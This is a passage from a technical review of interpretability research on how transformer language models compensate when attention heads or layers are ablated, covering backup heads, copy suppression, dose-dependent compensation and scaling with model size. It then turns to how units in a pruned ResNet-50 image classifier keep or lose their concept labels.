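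Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same heads using zero ablation and a single sentence template. The intact model's margin in this setup was 2.57. The table compares the summed effects of removing each head alone with the effect of removing them all together.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects on the margin | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
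| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers lowers the margin by 0.28, and removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. A margin of 2.57 makes "Mary" about 13 times as probable as "John". The ratio is about 10 without the name movers and about 3.6 without all eleven heads. The model still favors the right name after losing every documented name mover and backup, so the eleven heads cannot be the only ones that help.

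The direct contributions to the margin show how much changes behind this small loss.

| Source | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin, including other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backup heads' contribution rises by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.17, so about half of the compensation among attention heads comes from outside the documented backup group.

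Much of this other half probably comes from the two heads that oppose the name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in ordinary text, head 10.7 attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the opposing heads suppress it. Removing the name movers leaves these heads less to suppress, so the margin recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to heads 10.7 and 11.10, and find that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

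The results so far don't show whether the backups matter because their outputs change or simply because they are there, like the second dog-head detector in the earlier example. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' outputs compensates for part of the loss, which simple redundancy would not explain.

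### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had made GPT-2 small robust to missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2 small.

Their model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, with the architecture of DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The task was factual recall, with 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". McGrath and colleagues removed one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by resample ablation, using activations from 15 other prompts. They then compared two measures of the layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer:

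- The direct effect is the change in the logit when the layer's output changes but all other components keep their intact outputs.
- The total effect is the change when every later layer recomputes its output from the damaged residual stream. This is what an ordinary ablation measures.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose an input they may need. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

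Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where downstream changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer adds 1.0 to the logit of "baseball", removing it lowers the logit by only about 0.3. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. For ablations beyond layer 13, compensation was incomplete on average.

Late MLP layers reduce the logit of the model's top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and part of the compensation comes from this erasure weakening after an ablation. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit and a later MLP layer subtracts 1 in response. Removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 2, even though no other component has taken over the attention layer's job. Weaker erasure accounts for more of the compensation when the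 ablated layer is later in the network. Other attention layers contribute more after early layers are ablated, but after ablations at layer 23, almost all of the compensation comes from weaker erasure.

The study measured only the recovery of one logit, so it doesn't show whether layer 20 also replaces features that later layers would have received from layer 18 or only restores the final answer. McGrath and colleagues say that distinguishing these cases would take experiments with several ablations at once. They also have no firm explanation of why training produces self-repair, even though a model in normal use never loses a layer. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks a component temporarily, which would favor networks that can tolerate the loss.

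### Self-repair in ordinary text

IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow tests, and removing a whole layer is drastic. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single heads while models processed ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset. They used a million tokens for most models, including several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, and fewer for larger ones such as Llama-7B. Their measure was:

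self-repair = change in the logit of the correct next token − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of every model family showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. When the same head was removed, other components sometimes made up for almost none of its contribution and sometimes for more than all of it, in which case the prediction improved. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relationship to the damage from removal. Averages like the 70% in the Hydra study are therefore a poor guide to what will happen on a particular input.

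Rushing and Nanda identified two sources of self-repair. The first is LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the model computes its logits. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number, S, that is proportional to the length of the stream's vector. Removing a head often shortens this vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

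(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rescaling alone has offset more than a third of the loss, without any head or neuron changing what it does.

On average, LayerNorm offset about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda describe this figure as directional, because they looked only at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect and limited every percentage to between 0 and 100. Some self-repair is a side effect of how the experimenter replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 90.66% of such tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

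The second source is a small set of neurons behind the erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in whole MLP layers. These neurons oppose a head's contribution, but less so when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda call this weakening anti-erasure. They removed a head just before Llama-7B's final MLP layer, which has 11,008 neurons. In more than 40% of cases, the most helpful neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They chose that neuron separately for each token, so this result makes the mechanism look tidier than it is. About 40% of the neurons in the final layer seem to change somewhat, in both directions, and many of these changes cancel out. The helpful neurons also vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

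Rushing and Nanda are not very concerned about self-repair when finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and should still stand out when self-repair hides part of their effect. That is reasonable for typical cases, but the IOI task is a counterexample. The three name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, but the drops from removing each one separately add up to only 0.30.

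### Conditional co-ablation

A backup head is even easier to miss, because removing it from the intact model may do nothing. Wang and colleagues found theirs by repeating their search after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure, conditional co-ablation:

1. Choose a primary set of heads, here the three name movers, and record the intact model's logits.
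2. Remove each of the other 141 heads in turn, with the primary set present, and measure how much the logits change.
3. Remove the primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still absent, remove each of the 141 heads in turn again and measure the further change.
5. Subtract the first measurement from the second for each head, and rank the heads by this growth.

Let z(S) be the logits after removing a set S, z(u) the logits after removing head u, and z(S, u) the logits after removing both. With z₀ for the intact logits, the score is

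growth(u) = E[z(S) − z(S, u)] − E[z₀ − z(u)]

Here E measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the intact model assigned to each token and averaged over prompts. E is zero when every logit shifts by the same amount, since such a shift leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The method can be used without a list of right answers, and it takes only 283 runs over the test sentences in addition to the intact one.

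A simple example shows why the second round of removals is necessary. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent. Head b is a backup and head n is irrelevant. Both have an activation of 1 in the intact model, and ablation sets it to 0. Suppose the model's output is

z = base + [q + (1 − q) × a_b] × w

where a_b is the activation of b and w is a boost to the right answer. Head n doesn't appear in the formula at all. With the primary set present, q is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever b does. Removing b therefore has no effect, and nor does removing n. Small changes in either activation have no effect either, so gradient methods, which estimate importance from such small changes, also give both heads 0. Any score based on a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone must treat b and n the same. Once the primary set is gone, q is 0 and the bracket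 equals a_b. Removing b now eliminates the boost, while removing n still does nothing.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight documented backups. They measured its performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
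| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal after the primary set is gone, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The subtraction helps because some heads matter in both conditions, and a ranking based only on the damaged model puts them near the top. The result also depends on which heads are removed first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When they used the 16 closest matches as the primary set, the score fell to about 0.40. Holding LayerNorm's scale fixed raised the original score from 0.941 to 0.983, so the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda described doesn't account for the backups.

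Despite the score of 0.941, only four of the eight documented backups are among the method's top eight heads, which makes it less useful for producing a short list. The comparison with intact-model scores is also limited, because the argument about b and n covers only information about one head at a time. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output tracks that of the name movers in the intact model reaches 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to "Mary" in the intact model reaches 0.96, although this requires knowing what a name mover looks like.

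The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their effects after removing the name movers, and conditional co-ablation looks for something similar. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. It has five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single removals, so its success doesn't depend on how Wang and colleagues chose the backups.

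The next test was whether the heads it finds improve the explanation of the circuit. Wang and colleagues had proposed that a complete circuit should respond like the whole model when both lose the same heads. For a circuit C, a model M and any set K of heads in the circuit, the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where F is the average margin. Their own 26-head circuit passed when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst K found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

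Gong and colleagues used a narrower version, in which they removed the name movers from both the circuit and the whole model and compared how much each margin changed. For a circuit without backups, the two changes differed by 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads cut the difference to 0.24, slightly better than the documented circuit's 0.30, while adding random heads gave 0.50. But adding heads ranked by their effect in the damaged model, without the subtraction, cut it to 0.18, and that ranking is much worse at finding the backups. A small difference is therefore weak evidence that the added heads are the backups.

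Evidence from other tasks and models is thinner, since nobody has documented a list of backup heads outside GPT-2 small. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the four main induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. They then removed ten more heads chosen by their method. Removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, but it did more damage than removing the ten next-strongest induction heads in only five. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between a head's growth score and its measured share of the repair averaged only 0.123 across four types of primary set.

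### Where the function was before the damage

Removing the name movers does not change the backup heads' weights. Head 10.6, for example, already attends to "Mary" in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the margin. Without the name movers, it adds 0.21. Rushing and Nanda also found that backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text when no heads have been removed. "Backup" therefore describes the role these heads play in IOI sentences, not a separate type of head that acts only after damage.

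A function can thus pass to other components without the network building a new feature. By the three conditions for relocation in the first section, this is a borderline case. The first condition holds because the name movers are gone. The third holds because removing the eight backups lowers the margin by 0.30 in the intact model but by a further 1.02 once the name movers are gone. The second is in doubt because the backups contributed 0.57 to the margin before the damage, so they were already carrying out some of the function.

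It is less clear why these heads do more after the damage. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can perform the same task, and that an earlier head that has performed it may signal to later ones that the task is no longer needed. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis, since each layer would improve on the prediction so far. To test it, they fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers receive, and the backups began to move names. But this swap also leaves out everything the layers in between would have added, so it doesn't isolate a "task done" signal.

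Rushing and Nanda noted that induction heads did not seem to be self-repaired, which they counted as evidence against their hypothesis. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) complicates this. It reports that mean-ablating the five main induction heads in each of several models destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the ability to continue repeated sequences. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 large, and it was 4.7% in GPT-2 medium. Other heads in these two models can clearly do the job, although they may have been doing it before the ablation.

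*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one after another. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. A second experiment cut only the direct connections from the removed heads. Copy suppression still weakened, but the backup heads hardly responded. The backup heads therefore seem to depend on wider changes in the computation, while copy suppression depends directly on the signal it opposes.

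The backup response also grows gradually. When Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps of 25%, the size of the backups' output rose by about 4% at each step, so the backups don't seem to switch on only when a head fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is always present, even in an undamaged model.

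## Whether compensation is switched on or always present

Ahmad and colleagues attribute much of self-repair to components that already oppose a signal in the intact model, as the copy-suppression heads do, and that oppose it less when the signal is weakened. The word "backup" suggests a different explanation, in which a component does little until another one fails. Ordinary ablation can't distinguish between the two explanations because it compares only the intact model with the damaged one, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the amount of damage.

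### The dose axis

Their experiments use pairs of statements that differ in one detail, which makes one statement true and the other false. A pair could be "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Rome". The model has to answer "True" or "False". Suppose that one neuron helps it decide, with a higher activation on true statements than on false ones. The midpoint between its two activations favors neither answer. The dose expresses any activation v as a distance from this midpoint, m, relative to the neuron's normal activation on that statement, a:

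dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of +1 leaves the model intact. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. At −1, it has its activation for the other statement, which inverts its signal.

For example, suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation gives a dose of (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2 on the true statement, which is twice as far from the midpoint as full inversion. On the false statement the dose is (0 − 4)/(2 − 4) = +2, which doubles the signal for the right answer. Zero ablation is meant to remove information, but in this case it pushes both answers toward "False".

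Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set contains equally many true and false statements, but the dose on a single pair can be far from 0. If another pair has activations of 5.0 and 4.6, its midpoint is 4.8, and setting the neuron to an overall mean of 4 gives a dose of −4 on the first statement. The dose is large because the two activations are close together. In the actual data, mean ablation gave doses as far as 5.1 from zero. Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the donor statement is true or false.

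Researchers who use these methods therefore don't control the dose, which varies from prompt to prompt. This could explain some of the variation in self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found, although nobody has tested that on their data.

### Opposition that loses its target

Ahmad and colleagues call the neurons they manipulate the core. They propose that the contribution of a later component to the right answer follows a straight line:

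E(dose) = own + γ × dose

E is positive when the component supports the right answer and negative when the component opposes it. "Own" is the component's contribution when the core's signal is gone, and γ is the strength of its response to that signal. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls, while one with positive γ is a relay that passes the signal on.

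In this invented example, the core contributes 4 × dose to the margin between the right and wrong answers. One counterweight has own = 0 and γ = −2, and everything else in the model adds a constant 3.

| Dose | Core | Counterweight | Everything else | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | +4 | −2 | +3 | 5 |
| +0.5 | +2 | −1 | +3 | 4 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| −1 (signal inverted) | −4 | +2 | +3 | 1 |

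Removing the signal takes away the core's contribution of 4, but the margin falls by only 2 because the counterweight's contribution rises from −2 to 0. The counterweight has stopped subtracting from the margin but adds nothing to it, though a researcher comparing the intact model with dose 0 might conclude that it had repaired half of the damage. At dose −1, the counterweight does support the right answer, but only because the core now supports the wrong one.

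If a component switched on after serious damage, its contribution at +0.5 would still be at the intact level and would rise only at lower doses. On a straight line, the contribution at +0.5 is already a quarter of the way from its value at +1 to its value at −1.

### One or two neurons and their counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. The core was one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models.

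Inverting the core's signal lowered the margin, summed over the two statements of a pair, by 53 to 57%. The paper describes this as the share of the verdict that the core carries, but that overstates the share. If the core carried the whole verdict, inverting it would exactly reverse the margin, a fall of 200%. If the margin falls linearly with the dose, the core therefore carries a little over a quarter of the verdict, which is still a large share for one or two neurons.

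The researchers used only the weights to find components that might respond, selecting those whose output raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong", including equivalents in other languages. Most were single neurons, and the rest were single output channels of attention heads or fixed combinations of neurons or channels. The paper calls all of these "directions". To measure a direction's contribution, the researchers set the core to a chosen dose on both statements of a pair. They then replaced the direction's activation on one statement with its activation on the other and recorded how much of the margin this removed.

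The core could affect 81 of these directions, because they come later in the forward pass. Sixty-eight had slopes clearly different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers had fitted each line to measurements at +1, 0 and −1. They then ran the models at +0.5 and −0.5, and the lines predicted the results with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

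The counterweights differ greatly in size. One neuron in Gemma, whose output favors "wrong", subtracted 2.1 logits from the summed margin in the intact model and added 1.1 at full inversion. The strongest counterweight in Llama contributed only −0.10 and +0.04 under the same conditions. With the core inverted, overriding the Gemma neuron removed 31% of the margin that remained on true statements, while overriding the Llama neuron removed 1.7%. So the count of directions that follow the law, 68 of 81, doesn't measure how much of the total compensation they account for.

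Several results suggest that the coupling exists before any damage. Many counterweights measurably oppose the right answer at a dose of +1, and the same components also respond in the base models, before instruction tuning. The match between the core's output weights and a direction's input weights predicts which directions respond most strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but not whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. LayerNorm rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the response in the three counterweights tested.

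The evidence comes from one task and one answer token. Because the researchers chose directions with readable outputs, the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes their sample, not the models as a whole. They also claim the law only for doses between +1 and −1, the range of activations that occur naturally on these pairs. Beyond −1, most responses level off.

Even inside that range, interpolating between neighboring measurements predicted the half doses better than a straight line did, with about a quarter of the squared error. The curvature is small, so the result is still evidence against a sharp switch. However, each measurement is an average over several hundred pairs, and that average could rise smoothly even if a component switched on at a different dose for each pair.

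### Name movers on the dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had already chosen the components. Their core was two of the three name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, and they paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names were swapped. Ten heads of the documented circuit are in later layers, where changes to the core can reach them. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights.

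Five of these seven are documented backup name movers. But the strongest counterweight by far was the copy-suppression head 10.7, with a slope of −0.89, compared with −0.31 for the five backups combined. Head 11.10, which also suppresses names, at first seemed to break the law because its response was curved. When the researchers varied 10.7 together with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight, which suggests that it had been responding to the core largely through 10.7.

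The remaining two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, did not respond measurably at all. Both are documented backups.

### Where the two accounts disagree

A component with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the intact model, because its contribution there is own + γ, which can be positive. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the eight backup heads' joint contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. If we treat that removal as dose 0, own is 1.68 and γ is −1.11. The negative slope makes the backups a counterweight as a group, but they already supported "Mary" in the intact model, so their increase can't be explained by their having less to oppose. The third name mover, 10.0, also has a negative slope in the dose experiment, even though it is one of the main heads that copy the right name.

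The dormant backup in the theoretical argument by Gong and colleagues also fits the law. Its contribution is (1 − q) × w = w − w × q, where q is the strength of the main signal. This is linear in q, with own = w and γ = −w. A dormant component, meaning one whose removal from the intact model has no effect, can therefore still respond in proportion to every small weakening of the signal.

Freezing a component at its intact output, as Gong and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because it stops the component from reducing its opposition just as it stops it from contributing something new. In the invented example above, freezing the counterweight at −2 would lower the margin at dose 0 from 3 to 1, even though the counterweight never takes over any of the core's work.

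Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, provide a measure that fits both accounts. They define the interaction between a head and the rest of the model as the loss from corrupting that head in an intact run minus the gain from restoring it in a run on a corrupted input. For the two dog-head detectors, either of which suffices, removing A causes a loss of 0 and restoring A alone produces a gain of 100, so the interaction is −100. Backup name movers also have negative interactions, which is why removing them from the intact model reveals so little. But a negative interaction can arise without any component changing its behavior, as it does with A and B.

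Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six IOI heads step by step toward their corrupted values. For name mover 9.9, the interaction was negative and grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Like the gradual backup response that Gong and colleagues measured, this favors gradual compensation over a switch, again on average.

The two accounts differ on what happens when the main signal weakens only slightly. If compensation is always present, the other components should respond at once and in proportion. If it switches on, they should stay at their intact level until the signal weakens past some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation would contradict their account, and that their experiments don't rule out such a component.

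Their dose axis might even miss such a component. Setting the name movers to dose 0 removes the difference between the two names but keeps what their outputs share across the two sentences. The shared part could include a signal that some name has already been copied. Rushing and Nanda suggested that backup heads respond to the absence of such a signal. If so, the backup heads would stay inactive at every dose. Zero ablation also removes the shared part.

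Heads 10.1 and 10.6, the two documented backups that did not respond measurably on the dose axis, are possible candidates, but their lack of response could have other causes. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing all three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues varied only two, and the two teams measured contributions differently.

An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by reducing the name movers' shared output and their name-specific output independently, in small steps, and recording each backup head's contribution on individual sentences. A contribution that rose in proportion to the reduction from the first step would support compensation that is always present, while one that stayed flat before rising would indicate a switch. Testing doses slightly above +1, which nobody has reported, would also help, because a backup head acting as a counterweight should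 then contribute even less than in the intact model, while one that is already off should show no further drop.

### Accounting for the repair

Whichever account is right for a given head, researchers can measure how much each kind of response contributes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* does this for retrieval heads, which include the name movers, on IOI sentences:

output harm = deficit − released suppression − backup response − normalization

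The deficit is the direct contribution to the margin that the damaged heads have lost. Released suppression is how much less the copy-suppression heads now subtract. The backup response is the net change in all other attention heads and MLP layers, and normalization is the remaining change, from the final rescaling. Output harm is how much the margin actually falls. The equation holds by definition, so it can't confirm any theory of repair, but it shows where the repair comes from.

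In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the backup response 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalization. The copy-suppression heads had subtracted only 0.41 from the margin in the intact model, so they could not have supplied the whole repair just by no longer subtracting. The backup response is harder to interpret because it combines everything outside the two groups of heads, and it may include other opposing components that also subtracted less after the removal.

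### Larger models repair less

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* then compares six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same data in the same order, so the amount of training doesn't vary with size. Removing the same number of heads would cause different deficits in different models, so the researchers estimated the repair in each model at a deficit of 0.5 logits. In Pythia-410M, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, leaving the margin 0.05 higher than before the removal. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost.

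Released suppression explains much of this contrast. The copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has much less suppression to release. With release alone, 27% of the deficit remained in the smaller model and nearly 90% in the larger one.

A second experiment used 2,000 new sentences and deficits of about 0.8 logits. The last column of its results gives the harm when the researchers held both the main backup heads and the copy-suppression heads at their intact outputs. All values are in logits, and rows may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

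| Pythia model | Deficit | Released suppression | Backup response | Normalization | Harm | Harm with both groups held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
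| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The change looks more like a step than a steady decline. The three smaller models repaired the whole deficit, while the three larger ones retained 54 to 68% of it. Repair came mostly from released suppression in the 410M model and almost entirely from the backup response in the 1B and 1.4B models.

In the 1B model, one backup head supplied almost all of the positive attention response, but holding that head at its intact output raised the harm only from −0.23 to −0.13. Holding the copy-suppression heads as well raised it to 0.82. The copy-suppression heads probably suppressed less once the backup head no longer supplied the name, so either response could compensate for the loss of the other.

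Larger models still have backup heads. In the 12B model, the net response of the other attention heads was only 0.07 logits, yet holding 34 of them at their outputs from the intact model raised the harm by 0.30. More heads may respond in larger models, with changes that partly cancel out, but the researchers have not tested this explanation.

The researchers also hypothesize that suppression in later layers corrects an overshoot, and that it shrinks when there is no overshoot to correct. In the four smaller models, the prediction after some intermediate layer favors the right name over the wrong one more strongly than the final prediction does. In the 6.9B and 12B models, this margin is highest at the output. Overshoot and suppression often grow together during training, but that is only a correlation. The overshoot also disappears from the average curves when the researchers compare the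 right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

Repair depends on more than model size. The 7-billion-parameter model in the Hydra study restored about 70% of the lost logit after the removal of a middle layer, whereas Pythia-6.9B restored about a third of its deficit. The tasks, models and types of damage all differed.

### Quantized and pruned retrieval heads

Removing heads only roughly approximates compression, so the researchers repeated the analysis with quantization. They rounded the weights of selected retrieval heads to 4 bits and left the rest of the model unchanged. In Pythia-410M, they used a deliberately poor rounding scheme to make the effect visible. Quantizing ten heads reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits but reduced the margin by only 0.54. The heads were still active, so repair doesn't require a component to be lost completely.

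With a better rounding scheme and deficits as close to 0.5 logits as possible, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B. In OPT, another family of language models, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. The increase in Pythia was uneven at intermediate sizes, where two models never reached a deficit of 0.5 logits.

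For pruning, the researchers removed half of the attention heads, excluding the copy-suppression heads. When they chose sets with as many of the ten strongest retrieval heads as possible, repair declined with model size but remained positive. With more typical random sets, repair varied around zero with no consistent trend. Pruning half of the heads also removes many that could have compensated, which may explain the weaker pattern.

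An engineer who tests a compression method on a small model therefore can't assume that a larger model will tolerate the same damage. The small model may do well because other components compensate for damaged heads, and the larger one may lack that protection even if its heads are no more damaged. So far the evidence covers only one narrow ability, completing sentences with the right name. The experiments also left the copy-suppression heads intact, whereas quantizing a whole model would alter them too and could weaken the repair.

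## Compressed image classifiers: which units keep their concepts, and how explanations change

The retrieval-head experiments measured how much damage changed a model's output, but not whether the surviving units still represented the same features. Testing that requires labeling the units before and after compression and comparing the labels. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) did this for an image classifier and is the clearest measurement of whether features persist under compression.

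### Labeling units with network dissection

Frankle and Bau used network dissection, an automatic method for finding out which human concept, if any, a unit detects. As Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, explain, the method needs a large set of images with labeled regions. Their set, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. The procedure for each unit is:

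1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions.
2. Mark the regions of each image where the unit exceeds this level.
3. Measure how well these regions match the regions with a particular label, such as "dog".
4. Repeat step 3 for every label and keep the best match.

The measure of a match is

overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

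with both areas summed over the images. Frankle and Bau counted a unit as readable if its best overlap exceeded 0.05.

That threshold is low. If the unit's regions and the dog regions each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only about 95 of them, so most of the unit's strongest activations may be on something other than dogs. The threshold is still well above chance, since two unrelated sets of regions that each cover 0.5% of all pixels would have an overlap of about 0.0025.

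*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes network dissection's original threshold of 0.04 as unexplained, and notes that up to 37 units in one ResNet match "airplane". It adds that the method can't show whether the network uses a unit to recognize the concept, which would take an ablation to test.

Network dissection also looks at only one unit at a time. Zhou and colleagues found in 2017 that a rotation, which mixes the activations of a layer's units, can make the individual units unreadable while leaving the layer just as useful for classification. So if a unit loses its label after compression, the layer may still represent the concept as a direction spread over several units.

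### Pruning ResNet-50 in rounds

Frankle and Bau trained ResNet-50, a common photo classifier, on ImageNet and then pruned it in rounds:

1. Set the smallest 20% of the remaining weights permanently to zero.
2. Reset the other weights to the values they had early in the original training.
3. Train the network again from there.

The paper describes the removed weights as the largest, but this is evidently a mistake, since the standard procedure it follows removes the smallest. After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, or 16.8% after eight rounds and 10.7% after ten. All units stay in place, but with far fewer inputs.

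The reset comes from Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's work on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that could perform about as well if trained alone from the same initial weights. In larger networks such as ResNet-50, this works only if the weights are reset to their values from shortly after the start of training. Ordinary recovery training continues from the fully trained weights. Frankle and Bau chose the reset because they thought it would give the pruned network more freedom to learn new features, making any features that persisted more striking.

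They labeled 2,048 units near the end of the network and repeated the experiment with three random starts. The number of readable units and the number of different concepts held up, and accuracy matched the original network's, until about 16.8% of the weights remained. All three then declined. Concepts for objects and scenes fluctuated more than simpler ones and were more likely to disappear under heavy pruning.

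The total could stay steady even if every unit changed, so Frankle and Bau also tracked individual units. After 89% of the weights were removed, nearly 80% of the originally readable units were still readable, and about 70% of those detected the same concept as before. That works out to about 56% of the originally readable units keeping their concept.

| Of 100 originally readable units, after pruning 89% of the weights | Approximate number |
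|---|---|
| Readable, same concept | 56 |
| Readable, different concept | 24 |
| No longer readable | 20 |

The 56% figure may understate how many units kept their concepts. Some of the 24 relabeled units may have had two nearly tied labels, and some of the 20 may have slipped from just above the threshold to just below it. But some of the matches could also be due to chance, because popular labels such as "airplane" apply to many units.

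The figure also doesn't show what happened to the concepts of the other 44 units. Through the first eight rounds, some units stopped being readable but the total hardly changed, so other units must have become readable. Some of these may have taken over the lost concepts, which would meet the first two conditions for relocation. Frankle and Bau could have checked this because they had labels for all units before and after pruning, but they reported only totals. To test the third condition, they would have had to ablate the new units in the pruned network.

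### The effect of a shared start

Because of the reset, each pruned network started from the original network's early weights. The units may have kept their concepts because of this shared start rather than because features generally stay in place under pruning.

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020). They pruned 80% of the weights of a ResNet-50, reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and retrained. The retrained network lay in the same basin as the pruned network, meaning that the error stayed low along the straight line between their weights. They also counted how often various networks' top answers differed from the pruned network's.

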